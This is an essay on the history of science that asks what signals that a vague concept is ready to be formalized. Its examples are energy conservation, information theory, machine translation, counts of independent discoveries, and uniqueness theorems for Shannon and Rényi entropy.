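Mayer's and Holtzmann's figures are within 3% of each other, but both are more than 12% too low. The two men used similar calculations. A kilogram of air needs more heat to warm by 1°C if it can expand against the atmosphere than if it is in a closed vessel, and Mayer assumed that all the extra heat becomes work. The expanding air does enough work to lift 29.3 kilograms by one meter. By modern measurements, the extra heat would warm 0.0686 kilograms of water by 1°C, which gives a figure of 29.3/0.0686, or 427. The measurements available in the 1840s put the amount of water nearer to 0.08 kilograms, which gives about 366. Because both men relied on the same faulty data, their figures would have agreed however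 wrong the data were.

Joule's 460 came from separate evidence and was about 8% too high. Someone who trusted the closest agreement would have chosen the worse figure. Colding's friction experiments would have made this mistake more tempting, since they used a different method and happened to err in the same direction as the gas calculations. Joule later churned water with paddle wheels and eventually got about 424. The University of Virginia's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation* describes this as the number Mayer had deduced, a small example of how later accounts make the pioneers appear to agree more than they did.

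The pioneers also shared theory as well as data. Émile Clapeyron's 1834 restatement of Carnot's theory appeared in English in 1837 and in German in 1843, and Kipnis says that Joule, Holtzmann and Thomson had all read it by 1845. Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding had worked in complete ignorance of one another. *Kuhn Revisited*, an abstract for a history of science meeting in July 2026, expands the list to twenty pioneers and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. That doesn't show that they copied the principle, but it means that they can't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

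### A record kept in 1848

An observer in 1848 could not have known the work of all of Kuhn's twelve. Carnot's notes were not published until 1878, Hirn had not yet done his work, and Colding's experiments were not yet in print. Séguin had made his argument in a book about railways, which physicists didn't read. Kipnis surveyed scientific papers of the period and found Joule's name in 14 of the 25 from 1845–50, Carnot's in 11, Mayer's in 8 and Helmholtz's in only 1. The word "energy" was rare in the papers, but discussion of the mechanical equivalent of heat was common. Kipnis chose the papers with the help of bibliographies from 1872 and 1887, so hindsight may have affected even this sample.

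The observer could still have kept a useful record. For thermometers, it would have listed how far instruments of each kind differed at each temperature, data Regnault had already published. For heat and work, it would have listed each person's answers to specific questions, how that person reached them, and whose work they had read.

Two questions would have been especially informative. The first is whether a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, and Mayer, Joule and Holtzmann all thought so. The second is whether an engine uses up some of the heat that passes through it. Mayer and Joule said it does, but Holtzmann, who had calculated nearly the same amount of work per unit of heat as Mayer, said it doesn't, and Thomson sided with him. Séguin had tried to settle this by measuring whether steam gives less heat to the condenser than it receives from the boiler, but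 his results were inconclusive. Hirn didn't succeed until more than fifteen years later.

In 1850 Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion about reversible engines but gave up the assumption that no heat is lost. Four years later he expressed the new principle as the equation Q = U + AW. Here Q is the heat supplied to a body, W is the work it does on its surroundings, and A converts work into units of heat. U is the change in what physicists now call internal energy, which depends only on the body's state. After a full cycle the steam in an engine returns to its original state, so U is 0 and Q equals AW. Any engine that does work must therefore use up heat, which conflicts with Holtzmann's position.

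## Engineering demand and the theory of information

Most historians accept that an interest in engines helped lead people to the conservation of energy. If practical needs usually precede successful formalizations, they would be a convenient sign that a problem is ready to be formalized, since an observer can easily see what people want to build and how much they are spending on it. The strongest example is probably the theory of information, which came out of a century of work on telegraphs and telephones.

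### What telegraph engineers needed to decide

In *Certain factors affecting telegraph speed* (1924), Harry Nyquist of the American telephone company AT&T described the engineer's problem as sending the most "intelligence" over a circuit with a limited frequency range, without interfering with other circuits. He asked how many strengths of current a telegraph should use. Ordinary Morse circuits used two, while submarine cables used three.

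Suppose that each character consists of n signal elements and each element can take m current values, which allows mⁿ different characters. To compare two systems fairly, Nyquist required them to offer the same number of characters, so n log m must be the same for both. If the line carries a fixed number of elements per second, the speed is inversely proportional to n, and therefore proportional to log m:

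W = K log m

Here W is the speed of transmitting intelligence and K is a constant. Using three current values instead of two raises the speed by 58%, and using four doubles it. Doubling it again requires sixteen values.

Nyquist already measured something other than the number of characters sent. A code with three elements and three current values has 27 characters, and one with five elements and two current values has 32. The first code sends characters 1.67 times as fast as the second, but his formula gives a ratio of 1.58 because, he explained, a character from the larger set represents more intelligence.

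Nyquist also saw that a predictable signal carries no intelligence. The inventor George Squier had proposed a cable code in which the current kept reversing, with a strength of 1, 2 or 3 units each time. Nyquist subtracted a steady wave of strength 2, which the receiving station could generate for itself. If the cable could take 60 volts, Squier's code would use 40 of them to send this wave.

Interference limits how many different strengths of current a signal can use, because a weak current with interference added must not be mistaken for a stronger current with interference subtracted. Nyquist explained this but had no formula for it.

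### Hartley's measure

Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, wanted a measure of information that would apply to telephones as well as telegraphs. His *Transmission of Information* (1928) based this measure on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". He called information "a very elastic term" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*) and described communication as a series of selections, each ruling out alternatives. In "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruit and the last rules out other colors.

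If a sender makes n selections from s symbols, there are sⁿ possible sequences. This number grows exponentially with the length of the message, but a message twice as long should contain twice as much information. Hartley therefore took the logarithm, which gives n log s. The result doesn't depend on how one divides the selections. For example, a teleprinter letter can count as one choice among 32 symbols or five choices between two, and both give the same amount of information because log 32 equals 5 log 2.

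The engineer John Pierce, who often saw Shannon at Bell Laboratories after the war, thought Hartley's definition looked very modern in retrospect but had not solved many difficult problems. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), Pierce reports that he and Shannon both considered Nyquist's work more fruitful.

In 1936 Edwin Armstrong showed that frequency modulation could overcome noise by using a wider band of frequencies. In 1939 Homer Dudley described the vocoder, which sends speech through a narrower band by transmitting instructions for a speaking machine at the other end. Military engineers added several kinds of pulse modulation. As Pierce says, nobody could yet measure what these systems delivered, so anyone choosing among them had to compare them without such a measure.

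### Why Shannon could ignore meaning

Shannon told Pierce that he had been working toward the theory as early as 1940, before he joined Bell Laboratories. During the war he also worked there on cryptography, which raises the similar question of how much of a coded message an eavesdropper must intercept before only one solution is plausible.

If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸, so identifying the key takes about 88 bits. A letter could carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, if all letters were equally likely and independent. But English is predictable, and Shannon later estimated that each letter carries only about 1 bit. The difference, about 3.7 bits per intercepted letter, is evidence about the key, so about 24 letters should be enough to identify it. The calculation requires knowing how predictable English is, but not what the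 message is about.

Engineers had their own reason to ignore the content of messages. They had to design a telephone line before they knew what anyone would say on it, so it had to work for every message someone might send. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) concluded from this that meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Warren Weaver wrote in his introduction to the theory that a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can be exactly equivalent as information.

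Shannon's measure of information includes the probabilities of messages because engineers can use them to save transmission time. Samuel Morse's code, for example, gave the shortest signal to E, the most common letter in English. In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Hartley's measure, which ignores these probabilities, gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits per letter. The entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 uses exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. Shannon also proved that only entropy meets a short list of requirements, but his coding theorems show why it matters to engineers.

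### What a noisy channel can carry

Suppose that a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise changes 1% of them. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. Shannon pointed out that by this reasoning a channel that gets half the digits wrong would still deliver 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The mistake is to ignore that the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If each digit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the information needed to locate the errors is

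H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per digit. This leaves a capacity of

C = 1 − H(p)

bits for each use of the channel. With 1% errors, H is 0.081, so the channel delivers 919 bits a second. With 50% errors it delivers none. With 11% errors, the two terms of H are about 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to 0.5, so the capacity is about half a bit per use.

The simplest protection against noise is repetition. If the sender repeats each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 11% to 3.4%. With five repetitions it falls to 1.1%, but the channel then carries only one-fifth as many message digits. Sending messages with almost no errors therefore seems to require sending them extremely slowly.

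Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as we like at any transmission rate below a channel's capacity, and that no code can do so at a rate above it.

For example, we can send 4,500 message digits in a block of 10,000 channel digits, which is a rate of 0.45. For each of the 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, we choose a codeword by tossing a coin 10,000 times, and we give the sender and receiver the same list of codewords. With an error rate of 11%, noise will change about 1,100 digits of a block, and the chance that it changes more than 1,200 is less than one in a thousand. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in at most 1,200 places, and the codeword that was sent will nearly always meet this condition.

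A wrong codeword will almost never qualify. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, fewer than 2⁵²⁹⁴ are within 1,200 changes of the received one, so the chance that a particular wrong codeword is among them is below 2⁻⁴⁷⁰⁶. With fewer than 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ wrong codewords, the chance that any of them qualifies is below 2⁻²⁰⁶. These figures are averages over all the lists the coin tosses could produce, so at least one list must do this well. Longer blocks allow rates closer to 0.5 and fewer errors.

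Shannon's proof of the noisy-channel coding theorem assigns codewords to messages at random, which is possible only because the messages' meaning doesn't matter. If a good paraphrase had counted as successful communication, he would have had to define "paraphrase" before he could state the theorem.

The theory also explained the trade-off Armstrong had exploited. Shannon's formula for the capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N), where W is the width of the band, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the random noise. Suppose the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the width of the band also doubles the noise, but an ideal code could then achieve the same capacity with about one-sixteenth of the power.

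Engineers had hoped for more practical help from Shannon's theory. His proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't provide a usable one, and no receiver could search a list of 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ codewords. Pierce recalled that engineers had expected to learn how to do particular things "simply by turning a mathematical crank", but that this usually failed on serious problems. They did learn which schemes were impossible. In 1973 Pierce thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare cases such as transmissions from spacecraft. Practical codes that came close to capacity on noisy channels arrived only in the 1990s.

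### Carnot's engines

Carnot's 1824 analysis of heat engines is a similar case. Engine builders wanted more work from their coal, and some hoped that air or another vapor would do better than steam. They could measure success without a theory of heat. Cornish mine owners, for example, compared engines by how much water each raised per bushel of coal. Like Shannon, Carnot left out most of the details, including the pistons, valves and even the working substance.

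In both cases, the demand preceded the theory by more than a century. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, 112 years before Carnot's book, and Pierce dates Morse's telegraph to 1832, 116 years before Shannon's paper. Noticing either demand when it first arose would have been almost no help in predicting when the theory would come.

### Computability and machine translation

Computability had a lasting definition before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. The demand for that definition came from Hilbert's question about logic. Businesses and observatories employed people to calculate, but they didn't need a definition of "procedure".

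Machine translation had strong demand but no theory. In 1949 Weaver suggested treating a Russian article as English written in a strange code, and argued that Shannon's theory would help with translation. The Cold War made American agencies eager to read Soviet science. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One organizer predicted that useful systems might be only three to five years away.

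The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained in 1960 why machine translation was difficult. In "The box was in the pen", a reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a box won't fit inside a writing pen. A translation program would need the same knowledge of the world, and nobody knew how to supply it.

The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation by 1966, when its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce, published its report. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. It recommended supporting research in linguistics as a science, without expecting quick practical results.

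The ALPAC report also found no shortage of human translators, so the need may have been smaller than the agencies believed. An observer in 1956 would still have recorded strong demand.

Engineers eventually met this demand for translations without defining what makes a translation correct. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to translate French using statistics from large collections of text, treating each French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel. Language models now translate well, but there is still no generally accepted definition of a correct translation.

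### What demand can supply

Information theory and machine translation both had money and data. Bell Laboratories paid Shannon, and he took his letter frequencies from *Secret and Urgent*, a popular book about codes and ciphers. Translation researchers had government contracts and plenty of Russian text.

Telegraphy and translation differed more in their standards of success. Anyone can check whether a telegram arrived correctly by comparing it with the original, symbol by symbol, without a theory of information. But two good translators will produce different versions of the same page, and judging them requires understanding both. The standard also determines what a theory can ignore. A telegraph company could ignore meaning, which was almost all a translator's customers cared about.

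Demand for a theory doesn't supply the mathematics or guarantee that the quantity people want exists. Shannon could draw on Norbert Wiener's work on random processes, but he still expected readers to be surprised that a noisy channel has a definite capacity. People also wanted a theory of meaning. Weaver distinguished the technical problem from the problems of conveying meaning and influencing conduct, and recognized that Shannon had solved only the first. Shannon tried to define information more generally using lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, but Pierce thought this had led to nothing very valuable.

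Practical demand therefore appears before formalization and is easy to see, but it is probably a weak sign that a problem is ready. It was absent before computability was defined, and it is present for translation, the definition of life and many other problems that nobody has formalized. No one seems to have counted such cases, but I would be surprised if the likelihood ratio were much above 1.

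A more specific and possibly better sign is that the people who want a solution can test for success without using the vague concept and can say which features they don't care about. An observer could have seen that telegraphy met these conditions in 1924 and that translation did not in 1954. But these cases suggested the sign, so they can't confirm it. A clear test can even make a definition unnecessary. Chess programmers could always tell whether their programs won, and they built programs that surpassed the best human players without first defining what players mean by a strong position.

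## Counts of independent discoveries

Sociologists have been counting independent discoveries for more than a century, though no one has counted how often practical demand leads to a formalization. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them sunspots, logarithms, the telephone and natural selection. They took their cases from histories of science and followed the usual account where the histories differed.

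Robert Merton, another sociologist, called a discovery of this kind a *multiple*, and a discovery that only one person or team makes a *singleton*. His 1961 study used 264 multiples. The psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade compiling 1,434, the longest such list, as Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?*

These lists contain few definitions. About 25 of Ogburn and Thomas's cases come from mathematics, and most of those are theorems or methods. The clearest example of a definition is uniform convergence, the condition that makes Cauchy's claim about sums of continuous functions true. Ogburn and Thomas listed it as discovered by George Stokes and Philipp Seidel in 1847–48. They left out Karl Weierstrass, who had used it in an 1841 manuscript that wasn't published until 1894.

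### Merton's claim

Merton argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a singleton is a discovery that other people would have made if someone hadn't published it first. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also pointed to scientists' worries about priority. Scientists would have little reason to worry if nobody else was likely to find the same thing.

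This claim is hard to disprove, because a multiple confirms it and a singleton can be explained as a multiple that someone cut short. Worries about priority are also weak evidence. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed 822 structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. On average, the biologists estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper, but the actual figure was about 3%.

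In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned funders that if they supported only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might stop being inevitable.

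### What chance alone would produce

Several people would often make the same discovery independently even if no discovery were inevitable. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of finding any particular idea, independently of the others. Each idea then has one discoverer on average, but the chance that nobody finds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

When many people each have a small chance of success, the number of discoverers nearly follows the *Poisson distribution*. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k discoverers is

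P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

The table compares the expected numbers for m = 1 with Merton's list, as the historian Derek de Solla Price did in 1963.

| Discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

In this model, people find 632 of the ideas, and 264 of those (42%) are multiples. That total equals Merton's because the pool size of 1,000 ideas was chosen to produce it, so only the distribution of cases across the rows tests the model. The fit is good for two to four discoverers and poor for six or more.

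The two empty cells matter most for judging whether discoveries are inevitable. A list of multiples contains no ideas that one person found or that everyone missed, so the 368 unfound ideas come entirely from the model. In 1983 Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner reanalysed the historical data and preferred a different model, in which each discovery makes a repeat less likely because news of it spreads. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the chance model, some of which included news of successes and failures, or ideas that differed in difficulty. All six gave the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds, so even a model that fits the historical lists perfectly can't establish how many ideas were missed.

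### A count from 40 million papers

Li and colleagues looked for multiples in citation data instead of history books. They began with a measure of whether a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 100, b is 20 and c is 80, then D is 80/200, or 0.4. A high D means later researchers cite the new paper and have largely stopped citing its references.

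From more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020, Li and colleagues selected 12,564 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They counted papers that displaced the same most-cited reference as one multiple. The sizes of these groups had a *long tail*, meaning very large groups were much more common than the Poisson model predicts. Merton's list, Simonton's list and 880 cases from a database of protein structures also had long tails. Those collections don't rely on D, so the long tail is probably real.

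Li and colleagues take their results to support Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable. But a long tail can also appear when some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 ideas have an average of 0.5 discoverers and the other 100 have an average of 5.5. The overall average is still 1, but about 47 ideas have six or more discoverers and 546 have none, up from 368. Each of the 100 popular ideas is almost certain to be found, while each of the other 900 is more likely than not to be missed.

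### Does displacing the same paper mean making the same discovery?

As their main evidence that it does, Li and colleagues report that a high-D paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for labels assigned at random. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and almost any paper is more likely than chance to share a field with something it cites. Ordinary papers and their most-cited references would have been a better comparison.

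Two papers can also share a field without making the same discovery. One of the high-D papers is John Nash's 1951 paper on games, whose most-cited reference is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the gains from cooperation also built on that book. But Nash asked which strategies are stable, while Shapley asked how much each player should receive. If both papers displaced the book, this method would count them as one discovery.

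Two of Li and colleagues' examples show the difficulty. Church and Turing were answering Hilbert's decision problem, and their result is separate from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe Turing's 1936 paper as displacing Gödel's, and Church's as another reformulation of Gödel's theorem. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's unpublished data for the double helix of DNA, so their paper and hers with Raymond Gosling were not independent, although Li and colleagues say that the two pairs proposed the structure independently.

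The measure can also miss genuine multiples. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show that a single citation between two discoverers can change its sign. In 1964 Peter Higgs proposed an explanation of why some particles have mass, and he cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had just done the same. Later papers that cite both papers therefore count as citing Higgs together with one of his references, which moves them from a to b. Without that citation, Higgs's paper would have a D of 0.28 instead of −0.27.

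Englert and Brout's paper has a D of 0.15. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ, in papers that cite each other and have D values of −0.11 and −0.64. If Li and colleagues' data give similar values, their cutoff of 0.2 excludes all four papers, and so omits two of the best-known independent discoveries in modern physics.

### Reading the papers

Kim and colleagues tried a different method on about 330,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals. They used chains of citations to place each paper in an abstract space, where papers that later researchers use in similar ways lie close together. They then picked out 18,417 pairs of closest neighbors published in the same year.

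There were too many of these to read, so they checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. They judged 64 of the 80 to be simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. If they had counted close pairs without reading the papers, they would have counted these 30 as independent too.

The method did find some multiples that a search for similar titles might miss. In 2013, two groups of physicists reported realizing the same model with cold atoms, but one called it the "Harper Hamiltonian" and the other called it the "Hofstadter Hamiltonian".

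The 34 papers don't show how common independent discoveries are, because Kim and colleagues looked only at the closest pairs and then only at the most famous of those. The evidence of independence is also thin, since it consists of the discoverers' own acknowledgments, such as a note that they had recently become aware of similar work.

### How often teams are scooped

Structural biology provides a better estimate of how often discoveries are made independently because its records include some of the teams that were beaten to publication. Journals require biologists to deposit a protein's structure in a public database before publishing it, but the database keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same protein while both structures are hidden, neither could have copied the other's deposit. A team that then gives up on publishing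 still appears in the records.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. In one race, a team in California deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on March 27, 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited its own a week later. The Leiden team learned of the rival result while its paper was under review, and described the two arrangements as essentially identical.

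Earlier figures are roughly consistent with this. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, in which 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said this had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their current projects on average, the chance of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office ruled on only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period.

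These numbers suggest that some discoveries would not soon have been made by anyone else. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%.

Merton may be closer to the truth about important ideas. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. They estimated a protein's potential from information available before work on it began, such as how many papers already discussed it. Clancy notes that the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one.

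This makes a multiple less useful as a sign. If people work on a problem mainly because it looks important, a multiple partly measures the problem's popularity, which an observer could have measured earlier by counting the people working on it. Competition may also make the answers worse. Stein (2021) reports that teams finished the more promising structures faster but at lower quality.

### People who read the same journals

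Merton attributed multiple independent discoveries to scientists sharing a stock of knowledge and paying attention to the same problems. The First World War provides a rough test of how much this matters. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell 85% from its prewar level. According to a study that Clancy summarizes, the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that scientists drifted toward different subjects when they could no longer read each other's work.

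The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed for twenty years to solve a problem, and nobody he asked in America could help. When he asked a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Researchers who share only a question, as Church and Turing did, can still provide separate evidence with their answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence when researchers also share a method or faulty data, as with Mayer's and Holtzmann's figures for the mechanical equivalent of heat.

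A count of independent discoveries can double depending on what "independent" means. In *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, Stephenson and Macomber (2026) surveyed measures of how close a system is to a tipping point, where a small disturbance can have large effects. Cardiologists, machine learning researchers and others use such measures under different names. Stephenson and Macomber count between six and twelve fields that converged on similar mathematics, depending on the definition of independence.

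Even the lower count may be too high. The measure that cardiologists use came from a group led by a statistical physicist. Stephenson and Macomber classify the work on power grids as fully independent, but it uses "self-organized criticality", which physicists had introduced in 1987. They also found that between 1987 and 2010, researchers in different fields cited each other less than they would have by chance, but people can pick up an idea from a teacher or a colleague without citing anyone.

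### Independent mistakes

Merton remarked in 1963 that scientists had occasionally reached the same error independently, but he didn't count the cases. Ogburn and Thomas's list contains at least two such errors. One is the theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which Goethe and Lorenz Oken each proposed and anatomists later abandoned. The other is the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the list credits to Erasmus Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, although Ogburn himself rejected the idea.

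The structure of DNA is a more recent example. In 1951 Watson and Crick built a model with three strands and the phosphate groups on the inside, and dropped it after Franklin pointed out its faults. Linus Pauling and Robert Corey published a model with the same two mistakes in February 1953, apparently without knowing about the earlier one, so the wrong structure had more independent discoveries than the right one.

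Calculating a likelihood ratio for multiples requires knowing how often people converge on ideas that fail, and none of these counts measures this. Historians have little reason to collect such cases, and people who abandon a shared mistake before publishing it leave almost no trace. The protein database comes closest, but it records only finished structures, not the teams that gave up earlier.

### Do definitions behave like other discoveries?

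To count independent discoveries, someone has to decide which discoveries are the same. Ogburn and Thomas relied on historians, who can disagree. Ogburn and Thomas listed energy conservation as one discovery with five discoverers, while Kuhn counted twelve pioneers and Elkana denied that it was a single discovery. Hill and Stein count two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences are at least 50% similar, a convenient threshold but not the only possible one.

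When independent discoveries are formal definitions, mathematicians can do better than count them, because they can try to prove that two definitions pick out the same things. They can also show exactly where the definitions stop agreeing, as they did for the rival definitions of dimension. Someone who only counted discoveries would have to record those definitions as either one discovery or several.

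Agreement between separate definitions is also more informative than agreement between protein structures. A protein has its shape whether or not anyone studies it, so two competent teams should get the same answer. But two people can define a vague concept carefully and still choose different definitions, as Hartley and Shannon did with information. When separate definitions turn out to be equivalent, the informal concept probably allowed few alternatives. The rates from structural biology therefore can't be applied to definitions, which may well converge less often, though no one has measured this.

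### Could anyone notice a multiple in time?

Even in structural biology, a multiple gives very little warning. Someone with access to the hidden deposits could spot a race a few months before publication, but both teams would have finished by then. For definitions, the evidence comes even later, as it did in 1936, so a multiple is a lagging sign of whether anyone can state a formalization.

A count of independent discoveries may help predict whether others will accept a formalization. Merton thought that repeated discovery makes scientists more likely to notice a result and take it up. Few biologists paid attention to Gregor Mendel's work on heredity after he presented it in 1865, but it quickly became well known after three botanists reported similar results in 1900. A widely noticed formalization can still fit the informal concept poorly, and Gödel insisted on an argument about fit.

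The structural biologists overestimated their chance of being scooped ninefold. If that is typical, researchers seem to be poor judges of how many others are close to the same result. A dated, confidential register of attempted definitions, like the protein database, would show which researchers were converging on the same definition and preserve failed attempts. Researchers might also produce many separate attempts by giving the same vague problem to several AI communities that can't communicate with each other.

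## Uniqueness and invariance theorems

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one definition meets a stated list of requirements, apart from trivial changes such as the choice of unit. Like agreement between separate definitions, it suggests that there were few other ways to define the concept. An invariance theorem proves that an arbitrary choice within a definition makes little difference. Mathematicians often take either kind of theorem as a sign that a concept is natural, meaning that it depends little on who defined it. Weaver, for example, wrote that entropy "uniquely meets the natural requirements" for a measure of information.

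### Shannon's three requirements

Shannon wanted a number H that measures how uncertain we are about which of n events will happen, when we know only their probabilities. He set three requirements:

1. H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities can't make it jump.
2. If the n events are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. If we split a choice into two successive choices, the original H equals the H of the first choice plus the H of each possible second choice, weighted by how often that second choice comes up.

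Suppose that three events have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We could toss a fair coin to decide between the first event and the other two. If the coin selects the other two, which happens half the time, we choose between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The third requirement then gives

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

Entropy passes this check. The left side is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43, or 1.46 bits, and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.92, which is also 1.46 bits.

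Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p meets all three requirements, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. His proof begins with A(n), the uncertainty of a choice among n equally likely events. A choice among eight is the same as three successive choices between two, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s).

This is enough to compare A(3) with A(2). 3¹⁰ (59,049) lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). Since A increases with n, 10A(3) lies between 15A(2) and 16A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Using 3¹⁰⁰ narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59, and higher powers keep narrowing it, so the ratio must be log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The same argument works for any two numbers, so A(n) = K log n.

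For unequal probabilities, imagine six equally likely tickets, with three for the first event, two for the second and one for the third. Drawing a ticket amounts to choosing an event and then choosing one of its tickets, so

K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1)

Rearranging gives H = K(½ log 2 + ⅓ log 3 + ⅙ log 6), which is −K Σ p log p. The same ticket argument works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the formula to irrational ones.

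Shannon wrote that this theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that he included it mainly to make his definitions plausible. He expected the consequences of the definitions to justify them.

### Weakening one requirement

Shannon's proof relies mainly on the third requirement. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, Rényi replaced it with a weaker one that sounds just as reasonable: the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their separate entropies. He kept the other requirements from a list by the mathematician Dmitri Faddeev, which are that the order of the events doesn't matter, that H is continuous for two events, and that a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

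Shannon's formula is then no longer the only one possible. For any positive α other than 1, the following formula also qualifies:

Hα = log₂(Σ pᵅ) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this approaches Shannon's entropy. As α approaches 0, it approaches the logarithm of the number of possible events, which is Hartley's measure. All of these measures increase by 1 bit if we add an independent toss of a fair coin. But for the three events above, only Shannon's gives the same value whether we choose in one step or two.

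| Measure | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley (α near 0) | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Shannon (α near 1) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 1.36 | 1.42 |

Rényi explained the difference as a choice of average. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. For α = 2, we instead turn each number b into 2⁻ᵇ, average the results and convert back.

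Rényi proved, for a closely related measure of information, that among the many kinds of average, only the ordinary one and this exponential one are compatible with his other requirements. If we weaken Shannon's third requirement but still require some kind of average, we therefore get a family of measures with one adjustable number. Rényi noted that without the averaging condition, further measures qualify, such as mixtures of entropies with different values of α.

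Shannon's entropy is therefore unique only if we insist on the third requirement. Rényi's alternatives also proved useful. According to Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, they fit naturally into the theory of hypothesis testing, where a statistician must decide which of two probability distributions produced the data. Landsman considers Shannon's entropy a special case of relative entropy, which compares two distributions and was not among the candidates covered by Shannon's theorem.

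Someone who already likes a formula can also search for properties that no other formula shares and then present them as axioms. Mathematicians have proposed so many generalized measures of information that Aczél (1984) surveyed them in *Measuring information beyond communication theory* to explain why some might be useful and others not. A uniqueness theorem is better evidence if people would have accepted its axioms before learning which formula satisfies them.

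### Kolmogorov complexity

A fair coin is as likely to land heads 100 times in a row as to produce any other sequence of 100 results. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) point out in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* that probability theory therefore doesn't explain why the run of heads looks less random. A natural explanation is that the run of heads has a short description, while most sequences don't. But the ordinary idea of a description leads to contradictions. For example, the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" seems to define that integer in ten words.

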